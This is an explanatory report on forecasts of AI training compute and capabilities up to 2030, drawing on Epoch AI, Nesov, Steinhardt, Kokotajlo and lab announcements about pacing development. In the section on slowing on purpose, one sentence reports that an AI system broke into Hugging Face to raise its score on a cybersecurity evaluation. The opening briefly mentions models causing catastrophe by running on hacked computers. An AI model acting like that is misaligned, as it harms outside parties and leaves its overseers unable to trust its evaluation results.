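A reader of that post asked why he assumed only 5 times human speed when he had argued that models could run much faster. The reply was that running 4 times faster leaves an eighth as many copies, a poor trade for a system with only a couple of thousand. The post is about how such systems could cause catastrophes, and Steinhardt became somewhat less worried about two of the routes, hacking and engineered viruses, after working through the details. Engineers he consulted thought that a model running on a network of hacked home computers would be about a thousand times less efficient, so it would have thousands of copies instead of millions.

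He does not seem to have revised the forecast since. His forum account, jsteinhardt, has posts up to March 2025, but none after 2023 has GPT2030 in its title.

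## The case that current trends will hold until 2030

Steinhardt's forecast implied that training compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI expects growth of four- to fivefold a year until 2030, and its researchers have worked out what that would require in chips, electricity, data and money. They argue that compute drives progress in AI and that nothing now visible will stop it from growing before the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview with entries up to November 2026, still attributes progress mainly to scale.

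### Why compute comes first

Epoch AI accepts that better algorithms and data also improve models, but argues that both work largely through compute. The most useful new algorithms have been general methods that let developers use more compute, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Transformers changed the whole field without disturbing the growth in compute. Developers can also use compute to generate data, as they do in reinforcement learning, so a shortage of human text would increase the demand for compute.

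In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that greater scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, training compute alone explains 45% of the variation in scores among models with different designs and training data. Larger models also tend to be newer, so some of that 45% is probably due to better methods. Epoch AI calls the role of algorithms a key uncertainty. If researchers can find better methods without ever-larger experiments, models could improve faster than the growth in compute suggests.

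### How steady the growth has been

The compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% confidence interval: 3.7 to 4.6). At their fastest, mobile phone adoption only doubled each year and the number of human genomes sequenced grew 3.3-fold a year.

Training compute grew faster for the ten largest models at any given time, averaging 5.3-fold a year, but that growth slowed to about 4.2-fold around 2018. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments were small relative to the hardware available, so developers could scale them up easily. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they had to build large dedicated clusters. The 4.2-fold figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate since 2018 to 3.3-fold.

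Epoch AI concluded that the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Its researchers started from GPT-3, the largest model in mid-2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. They projected fourfold and fivefold annual growth in training compute and compared the results with their estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the two largest models with compute estimates in May 2024. The table also includes the two growth rates that a forecaster would have found using only data from before GPT-3's release.

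| Annual growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2×, all notable models before mid-2020 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 4× | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5× | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9×, the ten largest models before mid-2020 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the real figure | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The fourfold and fivefold rates bracket both models closely, but the researchers derived those rates partly from models that came out after GPT-3. A forecaster working in 2020 would have had a 15-fold range for Gemini Ultra, with the actual figure somewhere in the middle. That is still respectable for a forecast three and a half years ahead, and most people in 2020 would have guessed lower. The same method applied to 2030 should be about as accurate, getting the order of magnitude roughly right.

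### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI has separated the growth since 2018 into its sources. Each year, developers of the largest models used 1.69 times as many chips, trained for 1.53 times as long and used chips that were 1.41 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. (The three rates multiply to about 3.6, a little below the measured growth of 4.2, because some models lack one or more of the figures.)

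Training runs cannot keep getting longer. Chips and methods improve so quickly that if a run takes too long, a rival may start later and finish with a better model. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest runs would reach the limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029).

If training runs stop getting longer and the other two sources of growth continue at their old rates, training compute will grow only 2.4-fold a year. To keep the earlier pace, developers would have to increase the number of chips 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.69-fold. Epoch AI thinks they can. Its 2025 report cites evidence that the largest runs had already settled at around two months, while companies were building clusters of more than 100,000 chips and planning larger ones. The case that trends will hold therefore rests mostly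 on companies being able to keep buying, housing and powering many more chips.

### Four physical limits

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimates the largest training run that each of four limits would allow. Fourfold annual growth from the largest models of 2024 would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The researchers assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one company could use only about 10% to 40% of the available chips or power. Their estimates of the largest possible run are given as 80% confidence intervals.

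The researchers expected electricity to limit growth before anything else did. They began with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the surrounding equipment and cooling raise this to about 1,700, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use about 5,000 times as much compute. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States drew about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

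By one estimate, a single site could get 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030. To use more, a developer could split one training run across many sites. The sites would process training data in batches and need to exchange results only after each batch. On a fibre loop connecting the main American data-centre hubs, each exchange would take about 0.11 seconds, fast enough for 240 million batches in 300 days. The 2030 run would need only about 14 million.

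US data-centre capacity was about 40 gigawatts, and at 15% growth a year it would reach 90 by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 gigawatts of that, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of the AI capacity and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, that run would have 8 gigawatts.

The central estimate of power supply, eight gigawatts, is not much more than the estimated need of six, which assumes longer training runs. If runs stay at Llama's 72 days, the same arithmetic gives a need of about 17 gigawatts, twice the central estimate of supply. A company could pay for new power stations, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build and the added cost would be about 40% of the cost of the chips. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants in the United States were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. The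 researchers left this extra construction out of their range for supply.

Chip production depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, to package each processor with its memory, and on a few other companies to make the high-bandwidth memory. Capacity for both steps was growing by 30% to 100% a year. Epoch AI measures chip supply in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 16 million of them, working at 40% of their top speed. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be close to 100 million. The median projection was that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single run, well above the 16 million needed and enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

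Data limits a run because the square-root rule requires more tokens as compute grows. The researchers estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 2030 run would need about 800 trillion tokens. Images and video could make up the difference, but nobody knows how many tokens of training data a second of video is worth. The researchers' estimates ran from 2 to 290, which is why their range for data spans more than three orders of magnitude. They left out synthetic data, the text that models write for training. They estimated that producing enough of it would roughly double the compute a run needs.

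Latency, the delay in passing results between chips, sets a minimum time for a training run. A model's layers work in sequence, so each batch has to go forward through every layer and back again, however many chips share the work. Larger batches help only up to a critical size, which also limits how much of the training can be done in parallel. The study uses a batch size of 60 million tokens, which people have speculated GPT-4 used.

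Each layer needs four matrix multiplications in each direction. At 13.7 microseconds each, they take about 110 microseconds per layer. On these assumptions, with the delay rounded up slightly, a model with 700 trillion parameters would have around 900 layers and take about a tenth of a second per batch. Training it on 230 million batches would take nine months and use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The final range allows for the extra delay of passing results between servers rather than within one, and for the benefit of larger batches.

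| Limit | Largest run by 2030, 80% range (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, without synthetic data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. This is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model whose writing was rudimentary. Epoch AI therefore thought that AI could advance about as much by the end of the decade as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

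Only latency leaves plenty of room for the trend to continue. For power, chips and data, the low end of the estimated range falls below the trend. The study's introduction describes a model of this size as "very likely", but its estimates better support "more likely than not". But a shortfall would not be large. At the pessimistic end of the power estimate, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the largest models would be about a year and a half late, since the fourfold annual trend reaches that size in the middle of 2028.

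### Who would pay for it

The 2024 study covers what is physically possible and mostly leaves aside whether anyone would spend the money. It estimates that a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 30 million H100-equivalents, which would cost $900 billion at the H100's price of about $30,000. It also projects that chips will improve by 44% a year while prices rise only slightly, which would reduce the cost to about $200 billion. A run twice as long would need half as many chips and cost about half as much.

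*AI in 2030*, published by Epoch AI in 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP and that a cluster able to train one will cost about $200 billion, or nearly 1% of current US GDP. The compute figure is cautious compared with Epoch AI's own growth rates. Starting from Grok 4, growth of 3.3-fold a year would reach it by the start of 2030, and fivefold growth would give about seven times as much.

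A developer would not charge the cost of a whole cluster to one model, since it can use the same chips for other work. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted only each training run's share of the hardware cost, plus energy and staff. By that measure, the cost of the most compute-intensive runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval: 2.0 to 3.1). Epoch AI's 2025 report estimates that the compute for one model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run's cost started at $200 million and grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach about $10 billion by the start of 2030.

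The power needed for the largest training runs has been growing 2.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI's report projects that it will reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030, which only the largest power plants produce. Epoch AI describes the largest runs of 2025 as using "over 100 MW". Growth at that rate from exactly 100 megawatts would reach only about 3 gigawatts by the start of 2030, so the 10-gigawatt projection seems to assume a starting point several times higher. The report also makes a safer claim, that the largest runs will need several gigawatts. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's summary of the report, adds that power is unlikely to hold back scaling before 2028.

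Revenue is supposed to justify this investment. The leading developers' revenue had been growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI calculates that continued growth at this rate would bring in hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. The projection depends heavily on the growth rate. At the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together bringing in $6.4 billion a year. Doubling every year would raise that to about $200 billion by the end of 2029, and tripling would raise it to about $1.6 trillion. A $200 billion cluster would be conceivable in either case but easy to afford only if revenue tripled each year.

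Customers will spend that much only if AI is worth more than that to them. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of work tasks in the United States can be done remotely. In its model, doubling output in a tenth of those remote tasks raises GDP by 1% to 2%, and doubling it in half of them raises GDP by 6% to 10%. The model does not estimate when these gains would come. Investors can also pay long before the benefits arrive, as they did with the internet. Online sales took about a decade to match what companies had invested in information technology in 1999.

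The upper end of the report's growth rate for training compute is hard to reconcile with its figure for the world's stock of AI computing power. That stock was growing 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as training compute. Epoch AI points out that the largest runs occupied only about 2.5% of the stock, so they had room to grow. If runs stay the same length, however, the largest would occupy about 30% of the stock by the start of 2030 if training compute grows fourfold a year, and about 80% if it grows fivefold. One company might manage 30%, but 80% would leave little for rivals or users. Either the stock would have to grow faster, or training compute would have to grow at a rate near the bottom of the report's range.

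According to Epoch AI, the trend could plausibly break if investors or governments changed their minds, if chips or power ran short, or if AI began to automate much of its own research, which would speed progress up. Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty, although spending plans already covered the next generation of clusters up to 2028.

### From compute to abilities

A projection of 10²⁹ FLOP is not enough to predict what a model will be able to do, so Epoch AI also extrapolates benchmark scores, but only on tests where models are already improving.

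| Benchmark | What it tests | Epoch AI's projection in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | Solved in 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Research engineering tasks that take a person about eight hours | Solved in 2027 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics problems up to expert level, with answers that are easy to check | Solved as early as 2027 |
| PoseBusters | Predicting how small molecules attach to proteins | Solved in the next few years |
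| ProtocolQA | Open-ended questions about laboratory procedures | Solved by 2030, with large uncertainty |

Based on these results and on interviews and surveys of scientists, Epoch AI expects that by 2030 AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn a sketch of a proof into one a computer can check, and answer difficult questions about laboratory work. It expects researchers in many fields to have assistants at least as useful as the coding assistants of 2025, and thinks these would probably raise productivity on desk work by 10% to 20%. The productivity figure comes from trials with programmers. Of seven studies in one review, six found gains of 20% to 70%, but the seventh, arguably the most careful, found that programmers using AI took about 20% longer.

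The benefits would spread unevenly. Software and mathematics don't require a laboratory, and people can often check the results quickly. But a new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so almost all the drugs that reach patients by 2030 were already in trials when the report came out.

Epoch AI presents these projections as a minimum because they leave out anything that no benchmark measures or that models cannot yet do at all. In 2025, its example of a task on which models showed little progress was proving a substantial new theorem without help. It thought this might plausibly happen before 2030, and AI systems had done it many times by the end of 2026. The minimum applies to the range of tasks, not the dates. A model could solve a benchmark later than projected, or solve it on time and still be less useful than its score implies, because the test left out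 the messy parts of the job or because developers trained too closely on similar problems. Epoch AI acknowledges both possibilities, but argues that past benchmarks had the same faults and that solving them still went along with real improvements.

There also has to be enough computing power to put the models to work. The world has about three billion workers, who work about a third of the time, and about a quarter of their tasks can be done remotely. Giving each worker an H100-equivalent during the hours spent on those tasks would take about 250 million. Epoch AI projects a world stock of 600 million by 2030 and expects at least half to be available for inference.

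### Why there is no date for general intelligence

Epoch AI declines to predict when AI will be able to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. Its method extrapolates rising scores, and some of the hardest tasks have no score or one that is not rising. Solving every existing benchmark would not show that AI had reached that level either, since nobody knows how well those benchmarks represent the tasks that are hardest for AI.

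Researchers also don't know how much compute general intelligence would take. Estimates based on the computation that neurons do in a human brain, or on physical limits on the computation that evolution could have used, vary enormously. New methods may be necessary as well, and these are hard to foresee. For example, developers had long suspected that letting a model work through a problem at greater length would help, but the gains came suddenly, once reinforcement learning made this work well, so a forecaster extending the earlier scores would have missed them.

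Epoch AI also listed weaknesses that it was unsure would persist until 2030, including unreliable reasoning, trouble using long documents and difficulty acting independently in the real world. Some of these may share a cause, in which case one advance could fix several.

### What people mean by "hitting a wall"

All of these projections assume that more compute will keep producing better models. By late 2024, newspapers were reporting that researchers at the leading companies had begun to doubt this. Epoch AI replies that people use the phrase "hitting a wall" for several different claims, and that the evidence for each is different.

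The strongest claim is that the scaling laws will fail, so that extra compute no longer reduces a model's prediction error as predicted. Epoch AI found almost no public evidence of this but does not rule it out.

A weaker claim, and the one the press reports described, is that prediction keeps improving but useful abilities do not keep up. To test it, Epoch AI looked at GPT-4.5, one of the first models trained with much more compute than GPT-4. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Across many models, a tenfold increase in compute had brought gains of about 14% and 19% on the same two tests. GPT-4.5's gains are therefore what one would expect from about 25 times as much compute, so they don't suggest that scaling is failing. But this is one model and two tests, and a user might care about abilities that neither test covers.

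Some people claim only that scaling is getting harder, because each step needs more money, power, chips and data than the last. Epoch AI agrees, but argues in its analysis of the four limits that developers can probably keep overcoming these difficulties until 2030.

Epoch AI argues that developers do best by using a lot of compute for both training and inference (answering questions), although others say that training matters much less now that reasoning models improve by using more compute for each answer. Evidence to date suggests that roughly ten times more training compute can make up for ten times less inference compute, with answers of the same quality. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on inference and 1 on training, for a total of 101. It could instead use 10 units to train a better model that needs only 10 units of inference to give equally good answers, for a total of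 20. As long as this trade-off holds, more demand for inference gives companies a reason to use more compute for training too. It would stop holding if further training no longer saved much inference, and Epoch AI says that this point is hard to predict from existing data.

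## The case that growth will slow before 2030

Epoch AI's case for continued growth depends on having enough chips, electricity and data, and fast enough networks. Growth could slow even if none of these runs short. Investors may want to see results before they pay for the next cluster, and one training run can use only part of the world's chips. Companies may also be unable to raise more money, or may decide to hold back.

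### Longer waits between plan and model

Epoch AI itself gave a detailed version of the first argument in a 2025 essay, where it predicted that growth in compute would soon slow. Nobody knows how much a model trained on a thousand times as much compute would earn. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold expansion would cost around $10 trillion. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check what each stage earns before they pay for the next.

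Those checks take longer at each stage because the lead time between planning a new model and releasing it grows. A lab that wants more compute has to start further back in the supply chain.

| What the lab has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
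| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Between the first and last rows of the table, investment rises about 10,000-fold and lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

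Developers can rent a cluster big enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP by booking a few days ahead, but Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a cluster of its own. It expects to finish Hyperion, a data centre that will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. At the largest scale, chips are also scarce. The Dutch company ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver the machines that a chip factory needs, and a new factory in the United States takes about two and a half years to build, not counting permits.

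In Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

The delay reaches five years, even though the lead time grows by only about two years over that range, because the extra waits add up. Suppose OpenAI multiplies its compute by 2.2 in each round of investment and sees the results of one round before it starts the next. A 2.2-fold rise is about a third of a tenfold rise on a log scale, so each round takes about four months longer than the one before. The first takes 16 months and the fifth takes 33. Five rounds therefore take ten years instead of the five they would take on the old trend. At that pace, OpenAI would have about $130 billion of compute at the beginning of 2030 instead of about $520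 billion.

The delay depends heavily on that extra wait. The essay's main estimate is a year for each tenfold rise, but it also says the true figure might be "4 months instead of 8 months". In the calculation above, eight months would give a delay of about three and a half years, and four months would give under two. Lead times can also shrink. xAI finished Colossus, with over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could speed up construction further. Epoch AI still thinks none of this will prevent a slowdown.

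The assumption that investors wait for results seems more doubtful than the lead times. If a company orders its next cluster while it is still building the last one, long lead times delay the first cluster of each size but need not slow the growth that follows. Companies were already doing this in 2025, when they planned clusters up to 2028 without knowing what models trained on them would earn. The essay also concedes that better measures of a model's economic value might give investors the information they need before the model is on sale.

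The argument applies to a lab's total compute, not to the size of a single training run. Epoch AI thought labs could keep increasing their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their compute for training.

### How large a share one run can take

That option runs out eventually, for the world as well as for a single lab. The largest runs of 2025 occupied about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, and training compute is growing faster than that stock, which grows 2.3-fold a year. If runs stay the same length, the share that one run occupies after t years is

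share = 2.5% × (g/2.3)^t

where g is the annual growth in training compute. The share therefore rises 1.74-fold a year when g is 4 and 2.17-fold when g is 5. A quarter of all chips is ten times the starting share, so a run would need that many after ln 10 ÷ ln 1.74 = 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 3.0 years at the faster one. All the chips in the world would be 40 times the starting share.

The last column of the table below shows the largest run that each share would allow at the beginning of 2030. It assumes that 2.5% is the share for a run like Grok 4's, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025.

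| Share of all chips | Years to reach it at 4× | Years to reach it at 5× | Largest run at the start of 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 8.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 25% | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 100% | 6.7 | 4.8 | Not reached by then |

No company is likely to put close to 100% of the world's AI compute into one training run, and even a quarter would be hard. Reported figures suggest that developers have used 60% to 80% of their compute for inference. A company that owned a quarter of the world's AI chips and put 40% of them into one run would use 10% of the total. In 2030, that run would be slightly smaller than the 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI projects, and about an eighth of the size that fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give.

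After reaching such a ceiling, training compute would still grow as fast as the stock of chips, which is 2.3-fold a year on the current trend. If the stock instead tripled each year, the slowdown would be milder, and the largest runs possible under each ceiling in 2030 would be about 3.3 times as large.

Spreading a training run over several sites means a company does not have to power all its chips in one place, but it still has to own or rent them. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre, and developers can spread out the work of generating synthetic training data even more easily.

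Electricity is a similar but weaker constraint. The power draw of the largest training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year, while projected growth in AI's total power use ranges from 1.5-fold to 2-fold a year. Because these rates are closer together, the largest run's share of AI power rises slowly.

### How long a run should last

A developer can raise the compute in a run without using a larger share of chips by training for longer, but only up to an economic limit that Epoch AI put at about nine months. Suppose the developer cannot change its chips or methods once a run has begun, and that the two together improve at a continuous rate g a year. A run of T years that has to end on a fixed date then yields effective compute in proportion to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. With methods improving threefold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys improving 1.35-fold, g is ln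 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit on how long a training run should last depends on how quickly training methods improve. If they improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI's comparison of benchmark scores suggests, the best length is only 5.7 months. But developers can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started, so they lose less by starting early than the formula for this limit implies.

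The largest runs seemed to have settled at around two months by 2025, so longer runs are better seen as a one-time gain still available to developers than as a continuing source of growth. A developer who stretched a two-month run to 8.6 months would get about four times the compute from the same chips, enough to offset a ceiling on its share of chips for a year or two.

### When spending stops rising

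In 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, examined spending on AI in his essay *Slowdown After 2028*. The essay compares the computers developers used to train successive models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to give OpenAI 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, which together would have about 160 times the computing power. That means computing power would grow by a factor of 3.55 each year.

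Better chips raise the computing power that a dollar buys by only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth in training compute has to come from higher spending. The cost of a leading training system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. It would cost $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks companies probably cannot raise unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

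If spending levels off, growth in compute will slow to the 1.4-fold a year that comes from better chips. Nesov estimates that the computing power of the leading training systems will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. He expects developers to run out of natural text around 2029, so they would have no new natural text to train on as compute grew further.

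The effect on 2030 is smaller than that long delay suggests, because most of the slowdown that Nesov describes would come in the 2030s. Nesov estimates that the $140 billion system of 2028 could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Two years of growth at 1.4-fold a year would raise this to about 10²⁹ FLOP, the same figure that Epoch AI reaches by assuming that trends hold. Extending fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would still give a figure seven times too high.

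Readers of the essay questioned how sharp the slowdown would be. One estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of from spending. He multiplied yearly improvements in chip design (1.35-fold), growth in chip production (1.65-fold) and growth in the share of chips that one run uses (1.5-fold), and got about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. After the slowdown, he expected 1.2-fold from design, 1.3-fold from production and no growth in share, for a total of 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. At that rate, the 22 years would shrink to about 17.

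Another reader expected Nvidia to lose its very high profit margins, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Someone pointed out in reply that even a 60% cut can happen only once and would save less than three of the 22 years.

Improvements in what models can do also lag behind increases in compute. The reader who mentioned Nvidia's margins thought that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because researchers need time to learn how to use a much larger cluster well. He guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. A funding slowdown in 2029 therefore matters less for forecasting what models can do in 2030 than for forecasting the size of training runs.

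Nesov's argument holds only if AI doesn't earn enough, so it depends mostly on how fast revenue grows. A $770 billion system would cost almost four times the leading developers' annual revenue at the end of 2029 if that revenue doubles each year, but less than half of it if revenue triples.

### Reinforcement learning can catch up with pretraining only once

Some recent growth came from post-training, which is largely reinforcement learning and started with very little compute. Epoch AI's 2025 report notes that developers could soon use as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. If reinforcement learning begins at 1% of pretraining compute, a developer can increase it tenfold twice while only doubling the total compute used to train the model. A third tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. After the first two increases, reinforcement learning can therefore grow only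 about as fast as the total compute budget, so a forecaster who extrapolates these early gains will overestimate later growth.

Nesov also raised the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. He cited researchers who trained a model on only 1,000 worked solutions and matched models trained with full reinforcement learning. A second group counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded. Models did better after reinforcement learning when k was small, but the original model overtook them when given enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. More training did not raise that number. If that pattern held generally, the pretrained model would limit what reinforcement learning could add.

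Nesov expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028. Since then, AI systems trained this way have proved substantial new theorems, which is evidence against a low ceiling. It is unclear how much of this progress is due to reinforcement learning, because the pretrained models have also improved and developers now run many copies together on one problem.

A plateau in what models can do is distinct from a slowdown in compute growth, but it could cause one, because investors would have less reason to pay for the next cluster if the last one had brought little improvement. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, includes a plateau in its 2026 scenarios for AI up to 2030.

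### Slowing on purpose

Epoch AI listed tight regulation among the things that could break the trend. During 2026, developers began to hold back voluntarily. OpenAI paused training of its models after an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

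In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

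A single six-week delay has little effect on a forecast for 2030. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks, so one delay leaves the largest run about 17% below the trend. Uncertainty about the growth rate affects the forecast many times more. Anthropic has announced only one delay, but repeated delays would add up. If every yearly generation of models came six weeks late from 2027 on, growth would fall from fivefold to about 4.2-fold a year, and the largest run at the beginning of 2030 would be about 40% smaller.

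The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI progress to estimate how the measures would affect capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the pretraining delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

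Amodei's other measure is a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve the capabilities of later ones, and Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Because AI already speeds up AI research, such waits would slow progress with every generation of models. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

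Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These results support Lifland's but are not independent evidence, since Gould and Bostock ran the same AI Futures Project model. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two.

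A company that slows alone also loses ground to its rivals. Each developer might prefer that everyone slowed, but each gains by continuing whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes common standards to address this. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise those limits as safety methods improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, beginning with evidence that people could still monitor the model.

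OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.25, for example, gives a perplexity of about 9.5, meaning that predicting the next token is on average as hard as choosing among 9.5 equally likely ones. OpenAI does not give a number at which the first limit would apply, so a forecaster cannot say whether it would take effect before 2030. Such a limit would also restrain compute only indirectly, because better methods lower perplexity too. A developer could reach the limit with a smaller training run than the trend predicts and then have little reason to use more compute for pretraining.

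Laws could slow growth much more than these voluntary steps. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, but he calls stopping or pausing development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risks very small, much longer than the American lead. Such an agreement would break the compute trend well before 2030, but its likelihood can't be estimated from past growth rates.

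## The case that progress will run ahead of the trend

Daniel Kokotajlo, in his 2023 reply to Steinhardt, thought the forecast left out the effect of earlier models on the pace of progress. If GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, then a 2027 model should already speed it up substantially, and the abilities Steinhardt expected in 2030 would arrive early.

A first-order forecast handles this badly. A straight line on a logarithmic axis has a single growth rate, and forecasters measured that rate in years when people did nearly all the research. If models help to build their successors, the growth rate depends on how good the models are:

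growth in E per year = c + a × s(E)

Here E is the logarithm of effective compute, c is what extra training compute adds each year, a is what better methods would add each year if people worked unaided, and s is how many times faster methods improve with AI's help. While s stays constant, E follows a straight line. If s rises as E rises, E curves upwards, and a straight-line forecast falls further behind every year. Steinhardt's method allows adjustments for expected speed-ups, but he made none for this one.

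### How far ahead a speed-up would put the models

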